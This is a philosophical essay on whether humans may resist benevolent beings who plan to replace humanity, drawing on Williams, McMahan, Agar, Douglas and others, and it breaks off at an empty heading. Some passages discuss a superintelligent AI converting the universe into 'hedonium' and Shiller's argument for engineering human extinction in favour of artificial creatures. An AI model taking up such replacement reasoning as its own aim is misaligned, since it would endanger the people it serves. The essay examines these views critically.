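# Resisting benevolent replacement out of loyalty to humanity: permitted defence, tragic wrong or moral error

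## The thought experiment and the verdicts it could support

Resistance to benevolent replacement is a problem in moral philosophy. Beings wiser and kinder than humans (the replacers) plan to bring humanity to an end, and some humans (the resisters) oppose them, by force or otherwise, out of loyalty to their own species. The problem is how to judge this resistance, given that the replacers are right that the world after humanity would be better, counting everyone's good equally. Whether anyone could know this is a separate question.

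*The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003), ends with a version of the case. Williams was a lifelong opponent of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. In the essay, he argues against the charge of "speciesism", which holds that favouring human beings because they are human is a prejudice of the same kind as racism.

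Williams begins by denying that human beings are more important than other creatures in any absolute sense. They are more important to us, which he finds unsurprising. When we hear that people are inside a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Nobody outside our species has ever been able to dispute this preference. Other animals cannot argue with us, so the only question they raise for us is how we should treat them. Williams introduces the aliens as outsiders who can argue with us.

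### The aliens, stage by stage

Invaders who come to destroy us seem at first to pose no moral puzzle. Williams's model is the film *Independence Day*, which he calls puerile. He also recalls Robert Nozick's argument that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals would have to grant much cleverer visitors a right to eat people. Williams replies that if visitors did propose to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights at all. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought a man and the tiger attacking him were both in the right: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Aliens who come to help are just as easy a case, provided we can recognise what they offer as help.

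The next visitors are kind and revolting. Their apparent faces seethe with what look like worms. With patience we learn that they mean well and only want to live closely with us. Williams expects some philosopher to point out that kindness matters morally and disgust does not. He therefore makes the case harder by supposing that the visitors, without any aggression, aim to make the whole world more disgusting, and that nobody can get used to them. Nobody's life is in danger, but the visitors' good intentions do not guarantee a life that humans could bear.

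The next aliens are managers who look fine and are benevolent and reasonable. They have a much better record than humans at running peaceful societies, and they have found that such societies need running because too much self-assertion by one species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want us to join these aliens on principle, rather than give in because we could not win.

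Williams then divides humanity into two parties. The collaborators think the managers are right and side with them, while the resisters organise under banners such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to an ethnic or cultural group that fights off absorption by a stronger one, and he expects utilitarians to be among the collaborators.

Williams supports his main claim by comparing the resisters to Basque separatists, who see their cause as an ethical one even though "Basque" is not an ethical concept. The ethical concept is loyalty to one's own group. Likewise, "Stand up for human beings" can be an ethical appeal even if "human being" is not an ethical concept. The resisters are appealing to loyalty to one's species, and Williams says that "this is an ethical concept we already have". We use it whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We never have to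 spell it out because, unlike the aliens, the other creatures on Earth cannot cite their own species membership as a reason.

In the final stage, the collaborators need arguments for their position. If they could use only arguments peculiar to human beings, their position would be absurd, like that of Basques who favoured assimilation but could defend it only on grounds peculiar to Basque culture. So they must rely on principles that humans and aliens share. Williams does not think such principles automatically favour collaboration, since they might recommend only a non-aggression pact and living apart. But if the two species are to live together, nothing guarantees that shared principles will require even toleration of human prejudices. If the aliens see that toleration leads to injustice, anyone who accepts the shared principles ought to agree with them, and the collaborators win.

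Williams then extends the same reasoning to fair-minded, far-sighted aliens who know our history well. They conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve while humans are in it. Williams claims only that the collaborators might agree, not that well-informed, benevolent aliens would think this or that the collaborators would have to agree if they did. If the collaborators were reluctant, he does not see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not, by their own standards, one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left seems to him to be "Which side are you on?"

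These aliens and the invaders of *Independence Day* would both leave the Earth without people, and only their reasons differ. Williams sees this, and he returns to the supposedly easy case of the invaders to ask whether defending ourselves there is just another visceral human reaction. He does not say how the benevolent aliens would remove us. They might kill everyone now alive or let a last generation grow old without children, and a person could reasonably resist one more fiercely than the other.

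The problem of benevolent replacement also grants the aliens more than Williams does, by assuming that their conclusion is true. The resisters therefore cannot defend themselves by saying that the replacers miscalculated.

### What the question leaves open

Someone who answers "the human side" when asked which side she is on has reported a commitment. That explains why she fights, but it does not show that she is right to fight. A conscript in an unjust war can answer the same question with complete sincerity, as can a conscript on the other side, and the aliens could ask it of one another.

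Williams's own text supports this reading. He argues that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea, but allows that there may still be ethical arguments about its merits. He also grants that people who respect group loyalties are right to distrust the coercive rhetoric, lies and violence that often go with them. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and makes a similar distinction. He argues that being human can count morally, but leaves open the harder questions of when it counts and how much. Peter Singer, Williams's best-known critic, would answer the question of which side he is on by saying that he is on the side that does what is right.

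Williams stopped where he did because he thought the wish to justify every part of human life to some higher authority would end in self-deception or self-hatred. That is a reason to be wary of demands for impartial justification, but it is far from enough to permit killing well-meaning strangers, and Williams never says that it is.

### The words a judgement needs

An outcome is *impartially better* than another if it is better when everyone's good counts equally. Philosophers sometimes picture this through an ideal observer who compares states of the world. Roderick Firth described this observer as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". As Williams points out, we still need to know how a verdict about states of the world bears on what each of us should be trying to do. It takes an argument to get from the claim that an outcome is better to the claim that an act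 is right, wrong or permissible.

*Loyalty* is a commitment to a group because it is one's own, not because it is the best. A football supporter who switches clubs whenever another team tops the table is not loyal to any of them. The resisters' loyalty never depended on humans being the best, so learning that the replacers are better does not undermine it. Learning this also does not show what their loyalty entitles them to do.

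An act is *permissible* if it is not wrong, even if it is neither obligatory nor the best act available. Some philosophers believe in agent-relative permissions, which let a person give extra weight to her own interests or to those of people close to her. Traditionally, these permissions explained why people may decline to help others when helping would require a great sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes theorists who extend them to harming others in defence. It also describes the main worry about this extension, which is that giving extra weight to my own life might also permit me to trample an innocent person who blocks my escape. Resisters who use force need the extended version, because a permission to withhold help from the replacers would not cover shooting at them.

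A *justification* shows that an act was permissible in the circumstances, though acts of that kind are normally wrong. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong but removes or reduces the blame. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) describes a case that involves both. A man's car breaks down and he knocks at the nearest house to ask to use the telephone. He does not know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Her mistake is reasonable, so she has an excuse. But most people think the visitor would be justified in killing her if he had no other way to save his life.

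In McMahan's usage, a person *infringes* a right when she acts against it with justification, and *violates* it when she acts against it without justification. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it kills one workman. If the bystander was justified, she infringed the workman's right not to be killed. He still had that right, which helps to explain why turning the trolley is justified only if it saves far more lives than it takes, and why many people think that someone owes compensation to those harmed in this way.

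Philosophers call the bystander's defence a lesser-evil justification, because she acted to prevent a much greater harm, though it meant harming someone who had not forfeited his rights. The resisters can hardly use this defence, since by stipulation their success would make the world worse, judged impartially. The replacers are better placed to use it, if anyone can.

A different kind of justification applies when a man tries to murder a rival out of jealousy. The rival may kill him if nothing else will stop him, and the attacker has no complaint, because in those circumstances he has no right against that harm. That is, he is *liable* to it. Resisters would have a strong case if the replacers were liable in this sense. But the replacers are unlike the jealous attacker, and may be closer to the people McMahan discusses in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, who threaten others'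 rights but are morally justified in what they do.

### Five verdicts

With these terms in hand, there are five things one might conclude about a resister who fights.

| Verdict | What it would mean for the resister | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted defence | She was allowed to fight and has no wrong to answer for. | A shopkeeper knocks down a robber who comes at her with a knife. |
| Justified wrong (dirty hands) | She was right to fight, and she still wronged someone. | A union leader betrays a friend's confidence to save two hundred jobs. |
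| Tragic dilemma | It was seriously wrong to fight and seriously wrong to stand aside. | A woman can sit with her dying father or with her child in intensive care, and each needs her tonight. |
| Excused or blameless wrong | She should not have fought, but she does not deserve blame. | A man tackles a supposed burglar who turns out to be his neighbour's guest. |
| Plain error | She should not have fought, and she has no good excuse. | A manager gives a job to his cousin over a better candidate because the cousin is family. |

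Permitted defence and dirty hands are easy to confuse, because a decent person may feel terrible after either. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, gives the example of a candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss. His supporters hope he will make the deal, and they want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. If he does, Walzer thinks, he does the right thing and is guilty of a wrong. Walzer contrasts this guilt with the sadness of Augustine's soldier, who kills in a just war and regrets the killing but does not think he has done wrong. A resister who mourns the replacers she has killed might be in either position, and we cannot tell which from her feelings.

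Dirty hands also differ from a tragic dilemma. Walzer's candidate has a best option, even though taking it dirties his hands. In a genuine dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person must do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of a friend who has lost his mind and wants his borrowed weapon back is not a genuine dilemma, since preventing harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon on time. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* gives a much more convincing example. A concentration camp guard tells a mother to pick which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is closer to the resister. He must choose between staying with a mother who has nobody else and leaving to fight the Germans, so a personal loyalty conflicts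 with a much larger cause. Philosophers disagree about whether his case is a true dilemma or only a hard decision, and many deny that true dilemmas exist at all.

The fourth heading covers two kinds of case. In the first, someone has the facts wrong, like the man who tackles his neighbour's guest. Resisters who accept that the replacement would be better cannot offer that excuse, but they might still resemble Clare, a character in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Clare is a consequentialist, so she believes that people ought always to do what makes the outcome best. She saves her own child when she could have saved several strangers instead, which is wrong by her own theory. But she acted out of love for her child, and it would have been wrong for her to rid herself of that love, so Parfit lets her call the act "blameless wrongdoing".

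Parfit expects readers who are not consequentialists to deny that Clare did anything wrong. Given the same facts, her rescue is then a blameless wrong on one theory and permissible on another. Similarly, two people could agree on every fact about someone who loyally resists replacement, and agree that nobody should blame her, but still disagree about whether she should have fought.

Which verdict fits depends on several questions, taken in order. If people must never obstruct an impartially better outcome, resistance is wrong and the only remaining question is blame. If they sometimes may, loyalty has to supply a permission as well as a motive, and the permission has to extend to harming others. The next questions are whether well-meaning replacers lose their protection against attack, and which means the resisters may use against them and against bystanders. The question of dirty hands arises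 only if resistance can be justified on those terms. If neither fighting nor standing aside can be justified, the resister may be in a tragic dilemma. If she should have stood aside, either she has an excuse or she is simply in error.

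## What "impartially better" does and does not imply

Someone who grants that the world after humanity would be impartially better has granted one claim out of three:

- A: the outcome would be impartially better.
- B: the replacers may bring it about.
- C: the replacers must bring it about.

The thought experiment stipulates A and leaves B and C open. A compares two states of the world, while B and C concern what someone may or must do to get from one to the other. Even a consequentialist needs slightly more than A to reach C, since an outcome can be better than the present world without being the best available. Anyone else needs a further moral premise, and the resisters are entitled to ask what it is.

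### From a better outcome to a permission

A surgeon has five patients, each dying for lack of a different organ. A healthy visitor's organs could save all five. If everyone counts equally, it is better that five people live and one dies, but the surgeon still may not kill the visitor. The visitor has a right not to be killed, and that right would give him little protection if it lapsed whenever someone else could make better use of his body. Humans facing replacement have the same right, and A does not cancel it.

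Carlsmith makes the point about whole civilisations in *Being nicer than Clippy*. He writes that axiology, the ranking of states of the world as better or worse, "is no respecter of boundaries". It covers even what people do with their own homes and bodies. He imagines a man who wakes up among peaceful aliens who devote all their resources to making paperclips. They do not suffer, but they are not very happy, and the man could take over and make their world much more joyful. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the man should mostly leave them alone. It would be different if the aliens were abusing their children, because the man would then be preventing harm and not just putting the planet to better use.

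The replacers could object that humans are hardly peaceful, and point to our wars and factory farms. That is a reason to stop the wars and close the farms, which beings capable of replacing humanity could presumably do. They would need a separate argument to justify ending the species.

If replacement would be impartially better, universal consent would make it permissible for the replacers to carry it out. If every living human freely agreed to have no children and leave the planet to the replacers, replacement would violate nobody's rights. But the resisters do not agree, and the collaborators can waive only their own rights. Even if 99% of 10 billion people voted for replacement, the replacers would have no permission to kill the other 100 million.

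The method of replacement matters too. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about human extinction into three families. On equivalence views, anything bad about extinction lies in how it comes about. Further-loss views also count the loss of what humanity would have become and done. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we were gone. Someone who accepts A accepts that, impartially speaking, the replacers more than make up for any further loss, but she can still object to how they replace us.

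### Saving people and creating them

The replacers' most promising argument for B is a lesser-evil justification, like the one for diverting the runaway trolley from five people towards one workman. But the five people already exist, and they will die if nobody acts. Suppose instead that the main track is empty, and that diverting the trolley would kill the workman but somehow lead to the birth of five happy children. Hardly anyone would think that a reason to kill him. Many of those who would benefit from replacement are like these children. They would not be worse off without it, because they would never have existed.

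Their lives may still count for something. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) argues that bringing someone into a life well worth living benefits her. The benefit is "noncomparative" because she would not otherwise have existed, so she is not better off than she would have been. He thinks we have a moral reason to confer such benefits, and he recognises that this raises the problem of how to weigh them against benefits to people who already exist.

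*saving lives vs creating lives* argues that we have a weak, impersonal reason to add a good life to the world. When somebody already exists, we have that reason to help her and a further reason that concerns her in particular. This explains why paying people to have more babies is no substitute for buying bednets that protect children from malaria. But the essay also points out that a vast number of weak reasons can add up to an overwhelmingly strong one. Discounting the interests of possible beings therefore protects humanity only if there are not too many such beings. A right not to be killed protects humanity more reliably, because it limits what anyone may do to bring about more total value.

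The case for replacement is different if the replacers already exist and are in danger. If 100 billion of them were in orbit, running out of air, and could survive only by taking the Earth in a way that killed everyone on it, they would be seeking rescue, and a lesser-evil justification would at least be worth debating. "Better beings would replace us" could describe this case or one in which the replacers are safe and would like to have descendants, so anyone judging the resisters needs to know which case they face.

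### A worked example, and room for both

A simplified example illustrates A. Suppose there are 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, where 0 is a life no better than not living at all. Their total welfare is 500 billion units. The replacers would number 100 billion, each with a welfare of 80, for a total of 8,000 billion units, 16 times the human total.

Discounting the welfare of beings who do not yet exist can reverse the result. If welfare in newly created lives counts at a twentieth of the normal rate, the replacers' 8,000 billion shrinks to 400 billion, which is less than the humans' total. At a tenth, it shrinks to 800 billion, which is still more than the humans' total. Anyone who relies on discounting must therefore defend a weight below one-sixteenth, or lower still if there would be more replacers.

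But 16 to 1 is the wrong comparison, because it leaves out sharing. Suppose 10 billion humans could live just as well on 1% of the available resources, and the number of replacers is proportional to what is left. The replacers would then lose 80 billion of their 8,000 billion, and the humans would keep their 500 billion.

| Arrangement | Human welfare (billions) | Replacer welfare (billions) | Total (billions) |
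|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Replacers only | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Both, humans use 1% | 500 | 7,920 | 8,420 |
| Both, humans use 7% | 500 | 7,440 | 7,940 |

On the 1% assumption, coexistence beats replacement by 420 billion units. Replacement would still be better than a world with only humans, but it would not be the best outcome available, so even a consequentialist would have to oppose it. If humans need less than 6.25% of the resources, the break-even point, wiping them out makes the world worse than sharing it would.

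In the example, humans produce 500 billion units with 1% of the resources, while the replacers would produce only 80 billion with the same share. If the human population could grow a hundredfold on the same terms, humans alone would produce 50,000 billion units and the replacers would be unnecessary. So the example works only if the human population cannot grow much, or if a larger population would be far less happy.

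Now suppose that humans need 7%. Replacement comes out ahead by only 60 billion units of welfare. The replacers would remove 10 billion humans with a total welfare of 500 billion to make room for 7 billion more of their own kind, with a total of 560 billion. At a ratio of 1.12 to 1, they have a much weaker case to make to those humans.

The stipulation must therefore include a reason why the two species cannot coexist. Humans might need too large a share of the region's resources, or their presence might spoil the replacers' societies, as the last of Williams's aliens believe. Or whatever makes the replacers' lives so good might make the region uninhabitable for us. If some humans would keep attacking, the replacers have a complaint against the attackers, but hardly against their infant children. If the replacers could coexist with us but would prefer not to, the case for ending humanity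 fails.

### Bostrom's reserve for humans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a kind of coexistence in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes the passage and attacks it. Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that an act is permissible only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligent machine acting on this theory might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

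Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and giving the other hundred billion galaxies over to pleasure, so that only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure would be lost. He says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that someone with this preference can still place great weight on morality.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this reasoning about fractions is mistaken. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. Keeping the reserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings flourish there instead of 10⁴⁵ who would be happier still. He asks whether that would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. A murderer cannot excuse himself by pointing out that more than 7 billion people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, and doubts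 only that it is compatible with taking morality very seriously. He still called the idea "an astonishing compromise" several years later, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021).

Häggström is right that if morality requires destroying the reserve, the small fraction of the universe it occupies does not excuse keeping it. But his conclusion depends on the moral theory in Bostrom's scenario, which makes every act short of the best impermissible and so assumes C. The thought experiment about replacement stipulates only A. Without that theory, the comparison with murder favours the humans, because abolishing the reserve kills every human there is, whereas keeping it kills nobody, though it means failing to create an enormous number of happy beings.

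A reserve would also weaken the case for resistance. Carlsmith points out that distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense. He thinks competing for them is more like two countries racing to settle empty land than one country defending itself against an invader. If the replacers left humans the Milky Way and took the rest, resisters who kept fighting could no longer claim to be defending their lives or homes.

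### Whether the replacers might count for more

The surgeon and the visitor are equals, but the replacers might deny that humans are their equals. People feed carrots to rabbits and test medicines on monkeys, and many think at least some of this is permissible. If the replacers stand to us as we stand to monkeys, they may be allowed to treat us in ways we may not treat one another, which would let them infer B from A.

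Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that post-persons are likely to be possible. These beings would have stronger claims to help and stronger protection against harm than people do. He distinguishes this higher moral status from better character. The replacers are wiser and kinder by stipulation, which gives them better characters but not higher moral status, just as a kind patient has no greater claim to a donated kidney than a surly one.

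Agar is answering the bioethicist Allen Buchanan, who thinks personhood is a threshold. On this view, anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account has the full status of a person, and reasoning better does not raise that status. Agar replies that there can be a higher threshold. A language school puts students with quite different amounts of Spanish into the same intermediate class, but it still has an advanced class. Perhaps all humans are in the intermediate class. Nobody can say what it would take to reach the advanced one, and Agar expects this, because anyone who really understood the reasoning required could do it and would already be there. His evidence for a higher level is that we already know of three, which are rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. He thinks a fourth is likely because there is so much room for minds better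 than ours.

Agar then asks what post-persons might do to us. He accepts that it would be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop an accident that would destroy a town, so even persons are not completely inviolable. This is a "supreme emergency", in which the sacrifice prevents a great harm. Sacrificing persons does not seem justified in a "supreme opportunity", where it would secure a great benefit, which is why researchers must follow strict rules when they experiment on people. One explanation is that our capacity for practical reason protects us, and it would still do so if post-persons existed. Agar prefers the explanation that we are protected because nobody involved has a higher status than we do. If so, we would lose this protection as soon as post-persons existed.

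Replacement, unless it is a rescue, is a supreme opportunity, so it matters a great deal which explanation is correct. Agar supports his with our treatment of rabbits and monkeys, which suggests that higher beings may use lower ones for their own benefit. But these animals also lack the capacity for practical reason. Both explanations therefore imply that we may sacrifice them for benefits, and the examples cannot show which is right. An uncontroversial case of a being who can ask for a justification and still has a lower status than somebody else could settle the question, but we have none.

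Agar also thinks we should defer to much cleverer beings about moral status, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. He says this is why he accepts that 0.999... equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him. Moral expertise may work differently. People slowly came to see that slavery was wrong, without having to defer to experts, through arguments that both the enslaved and their owners could follow. The change also extended protection to people who had been denied it. If wiser beings went further in the same direction, they might well give monkeys more protection rather than give us less.

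Higher status may be easier to establish on utilitarian accounts, where, as Sparrow (2012) points out in *The perils of post-persons*, a being's status depends on its interests. Beings who lived for hundreds of centuries, or who enjoyed pleasures that we cannot imagine, would have interests that we lack. But the worked example already includes those interests in each replacer's welfare of 80, so treating them as a reason for higher status would count them twice. Sparrow also thinks it matters more whether post-persons would sacrifice us than whether they would be justified in doing so. That is a sensible worry about real post-persons, but the replacers are stipulated to be well-meaning, so only the question of justification remains.

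Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons. He argues that beings who never exist have no needs, and that we have no duty to bring such demanding beings into the world. This argument does not help a resister whose replacers already exist. Agar thinks that ordinary people whom post-persons justifiably sacrificed could complain only about the earlier decision to create post-persons, not about the sacrifice itself.

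Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, disputes even that complaint. Agar expects us to end up worse off because monkeys are worse off for living alongside humans. But humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. If morality requires post-persons to compensate those they harm, we might lose nothing overall. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that if ordinary humans lost some of their immunity to permissible harm, the distribution of that immunity among all beings need not be worse.

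Douglas also argues that the value of the new lives could outweigh uncompensated harms. He imagines a God-like observer deciding whether to add people to a world of only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas thinks it far from clear that adding them would be wrong. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* similarly argues that although writing and schools did some harm, many of us would say our ancestors had decisive reasons to introduce them.

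None of these cases is much like replacement. Nobody can compensate the dead, so Douglas's point about compensation helps only if humans survive or at least live out their lives. His observer adds people to a world that keeps its animals, and the inventors of writing did not eliminate everyone who could not read. To match the replacers' plan, the observer would have to exterminate the animals to make room for the people. Someone could accept Douglas's verdict and still be appalled by the extermination.

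### Whether "better" means anything here

Williams would object to A itself, because he thinks it makes no sense if it means that the world would simply be better. *The Human Prejudice* traces this way of thinking to the idea that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity believed this, and so did Luther, who thought that humans were wretched and that their wretchedness mattered to God. People who look up at the stars and conclude that we hardly matter make the same assumption. Williams notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey was less impressed than some of his friends by the size of the universe.

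Williams holds that there is no test of cosmic importance for us to fail. He applies this to insecticides. If we had to justify using them by claiming that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects, we could not do so, since the variety of insects is one of the most spectacular results of evolution. He thinks we cannot make sense of one kind of animal's flourishing being simply better than another's, and even if we could, he sees no reason why the better kind should be ours.

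Williams also attacks the ideal observer, who takes in the suffering of every creature equally. He argues that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet if he could. He thinks we have to care more about some suffering than other suffering to stay sane, and that we should not treat this as a bias to be corrected.

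If Williams is right, we don't need to answer a replacer who announces that the universe would be better off without us. That is a serious reason to reject some versions of the stipulation. But an outcome can be impartially better even if the universe doesn't care about it. Replacers and humans could both calculate which outcome is better by counting everyone's good equally, and they could check each other's work. The nightmare is also less of a threat to this version, because the calculation includes the good in people's lives as well as the suffering. A human life at 50 is well worth living, so the figures give no reason to destroy the planet and leave it empty.

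Williams allows for a point of view between the cosmic one and our own, since we might meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. The replacers are such creatures. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) goes further and suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host". These would still be somebody's norms, so Williams could accept them without giving up his argument. Their existence would not establish A either, since powerful beings can agree on rules that do not count everyone's good equally.

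Someone who finds A meaningless or false can still answer the conditional question. An atheist can ask whether Abraham would have been right to obey a God who really had told him to kill his son. Similarly, a follower of Williams can ask whether humans would be right to fight if replacement really were impartially better. Saying that one doesn't believe in that kind of better does not answer this question.

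### Denying the stipulation, or adding to it

Williams rejects A openly, but it is easy to reject it by accident, for example by saying that the replacers would never write anything like Schubert's songs, or that a world of contented machines would be sterile. If those losses matter impartially, A already accounts for them, and the world is better in spite of them. If they matter only to us, they may give us a reason to resist, but that reason comes from our attachment to our own kind and has to be judged as such.

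*Eigenism* (2026) makes a more careful argument with the same effect. It holds that individuals matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it, so flooding the world with interchangeable AI agents would not be an improvement. It compares the temptation to replace humanity to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. This may be a good reason to deny that some replacements would be better, but it doesn't apply to replacers who are as distinctive as we are and have much better lives, like those in the worked example.

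One can just as easily accept A and treat C as part of it. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* at least states the premise that connects them. He argues that if we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so. Because he thinks we may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives.

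Much of the argument depends on the premise about how much people would lose. If they live out their lives but have no children, the loss might be moderate for some and terrible for others. If they are killed, it is plainly not small. Shiller is also writing about what humans should do with their own future, whereas the replacers would be making the decision for us. A man who lives alone in a large house may have a strong reason to give it to a homeless family of eight, but the family would not be entitled to throw him out.

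Even B would not show that humans must give way. When two shipwrecked sailors reach for a plank that can hold only one of them, each may be permitted to try for it, and one sailor's permission does not oblige the other to let go. Whether humans are permitted to resist depends partly on how much weight they may give to their own side.

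## What loyalty justifies and what it leaves unjustified

Two people are drowning on the left side of a pier and one on the right, and a rescuer has time to reach only one side. Normally she ought to save the two. But if the person on the right is her brother, most people think she may save him instead. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use this case to explain reasons of partiality, which are moral reasons that exist only because of an attachment. The brother's life is worth no more than a stranger's. The resisters likewise need not claim that human lives are better than the replacers', so if they have a good reason to favour humanity, it is probably of this kind.

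If the rescuer chose the man on the right because he belonged to her own race, she would have no justification. We therefore need to know why a brother differs from a member of one's own race before we can ask which of the two a fellow human is more like.

### Relationships and loyalty

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same three philosophers describe Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny's view that reasons for partiality come from valuable relationships. A brother and sister who grew up together have a relationship that matters for its own sake, and it gives each of them reasons to help the other that a stranger lacks. Two people of the same race may have no relationship at all. The view explains both versions of the pier case, but it gives the resisters little support. A woman in Lisbon has no personal relationship with most people in Jakarta,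 and she might know the replacers better than she knows them if some replacers lived on her street.

Simon Keller thinks a sister's reason to save her drowning brother comes from the brother himself. He is valuable in his own right, like everyone else in the water, and his relationship with his sister explains why she in particular should respond to his value by putting him first. This view makes it no easier to justify favouring strangers of one's own species, since the replacers are valuable in their own right too.

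Keller treats loyalty as a matter of motive, and people can be loyal to something that doesn't deserve it. A gangster who goes to prison rather than inform on his boss is loyal. Keller also worries that loyalty distorts belief, as when a patriot talks himself into thinking well of his country's wars. Resisters who accept that replacement would be better have not let loyalty distort their view of the outcome, but it could still distort their view of the replacers. They might decide, for example, that such beings cannot really be kind.

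### Williams and his critics

Williams thought that favouring humans differed in structure from racism. In *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that few racists or sexists have treated "he's black" or "she's a woman" as a reason in itself. At first they gave no reason for discriminating, and when they had to give one, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. By contrast, "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own, and people who act on it do not usually cite human language or technology to justify it. Williams admits that this does not prove the preference is innocent, and a critic could take it as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

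That critic, Julian Savulescu, replies in Grau's account that the difference is accidental, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation. Pugh and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of outsiders who could dispute the preference for humans, whereas women and black people could dispute the prejudices against them. The replacers could dispute the preference for humans too, so resisters would have to give them a fuller justification than humans have ever had to give cattle.

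Savulescu also changes Williams's example of the burning building. He thinks we would be much less inclined to send every fire engine we have if the people inside were permanently unconscious. He concludes that we are moved in the original case because the people inside are probably persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness and autonomy. A kind alien also has those capacities.

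His variation shows that personhood matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that being human adds nothing. To test that, we would have to hold personhood fixed by imagining one human and one equally self-aware alien in the building, with time to save only one. Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that a rescuer may choose the human. Grau mentions a different kind of evidence, the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness to respect, yet it matters to us that it was a human being.

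Savulescu further objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to a genetic structure or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon. We would hardly care, so he infers that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that we would go on regarding our silicon neighbours as human, because the idea of humanity that matters in ethics is an everyday one that predates genetics. This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary of the group less secure. If people made of silicon can be human in the everyday sense, replacers who lived among us for a few centuries might come to be human too, and loyalty to humanity would then include them.

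Peter Singer regards loyalty to one's species as a tribal instinct, like loyalty to one's race or country, right or wrong. He would therefore side with whoever does what is right. But if humans may fight to stay alive, the resisters are doing nothing wrong, and Singer has no objection to joining them. He can recommend the replacers' side only if their plan is right, and we have assumed only that its outcome would be better.

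Jeff McMahan's objection is more limited. As a moral individualist, he thinks how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics rather than its group, though he allows that special relations may also count for something. According to Pugh and colleagues, he holds that partiality to one's species could justify doing at most "marginally more" for its members and cannot lower the respect due to persons outside it. When critics point to the special way we treat the human dead, he asks whether our practices refute his theory or his theory shows that we should change them.

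In *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, Patrone (2013) defends Williams against Savulescu. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and she connects it with his wider criticisms of moral theory. If Diamond is right, Williams was questioning whether people need a theory that ranks humans against aliens before they may care about one another, so it is a mistake to read "she is human" as the first premise of such a theory.

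This reading protects Williams from the charge that his theory is bad, but it does not help the resisters justify a war. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the question of how to tell acceptable group loyalties from unacceptable ones.

According to Grau, Savulescu thinks that if superior beings were trying to kill someone for the sake of a better world, self-interest could justify that person in resisting, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert even when morality requires him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be morally defensible. A deserter may be rational, and we may sympathise with him, but on Savulescu's description he still abandons his duty.

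### A history in common

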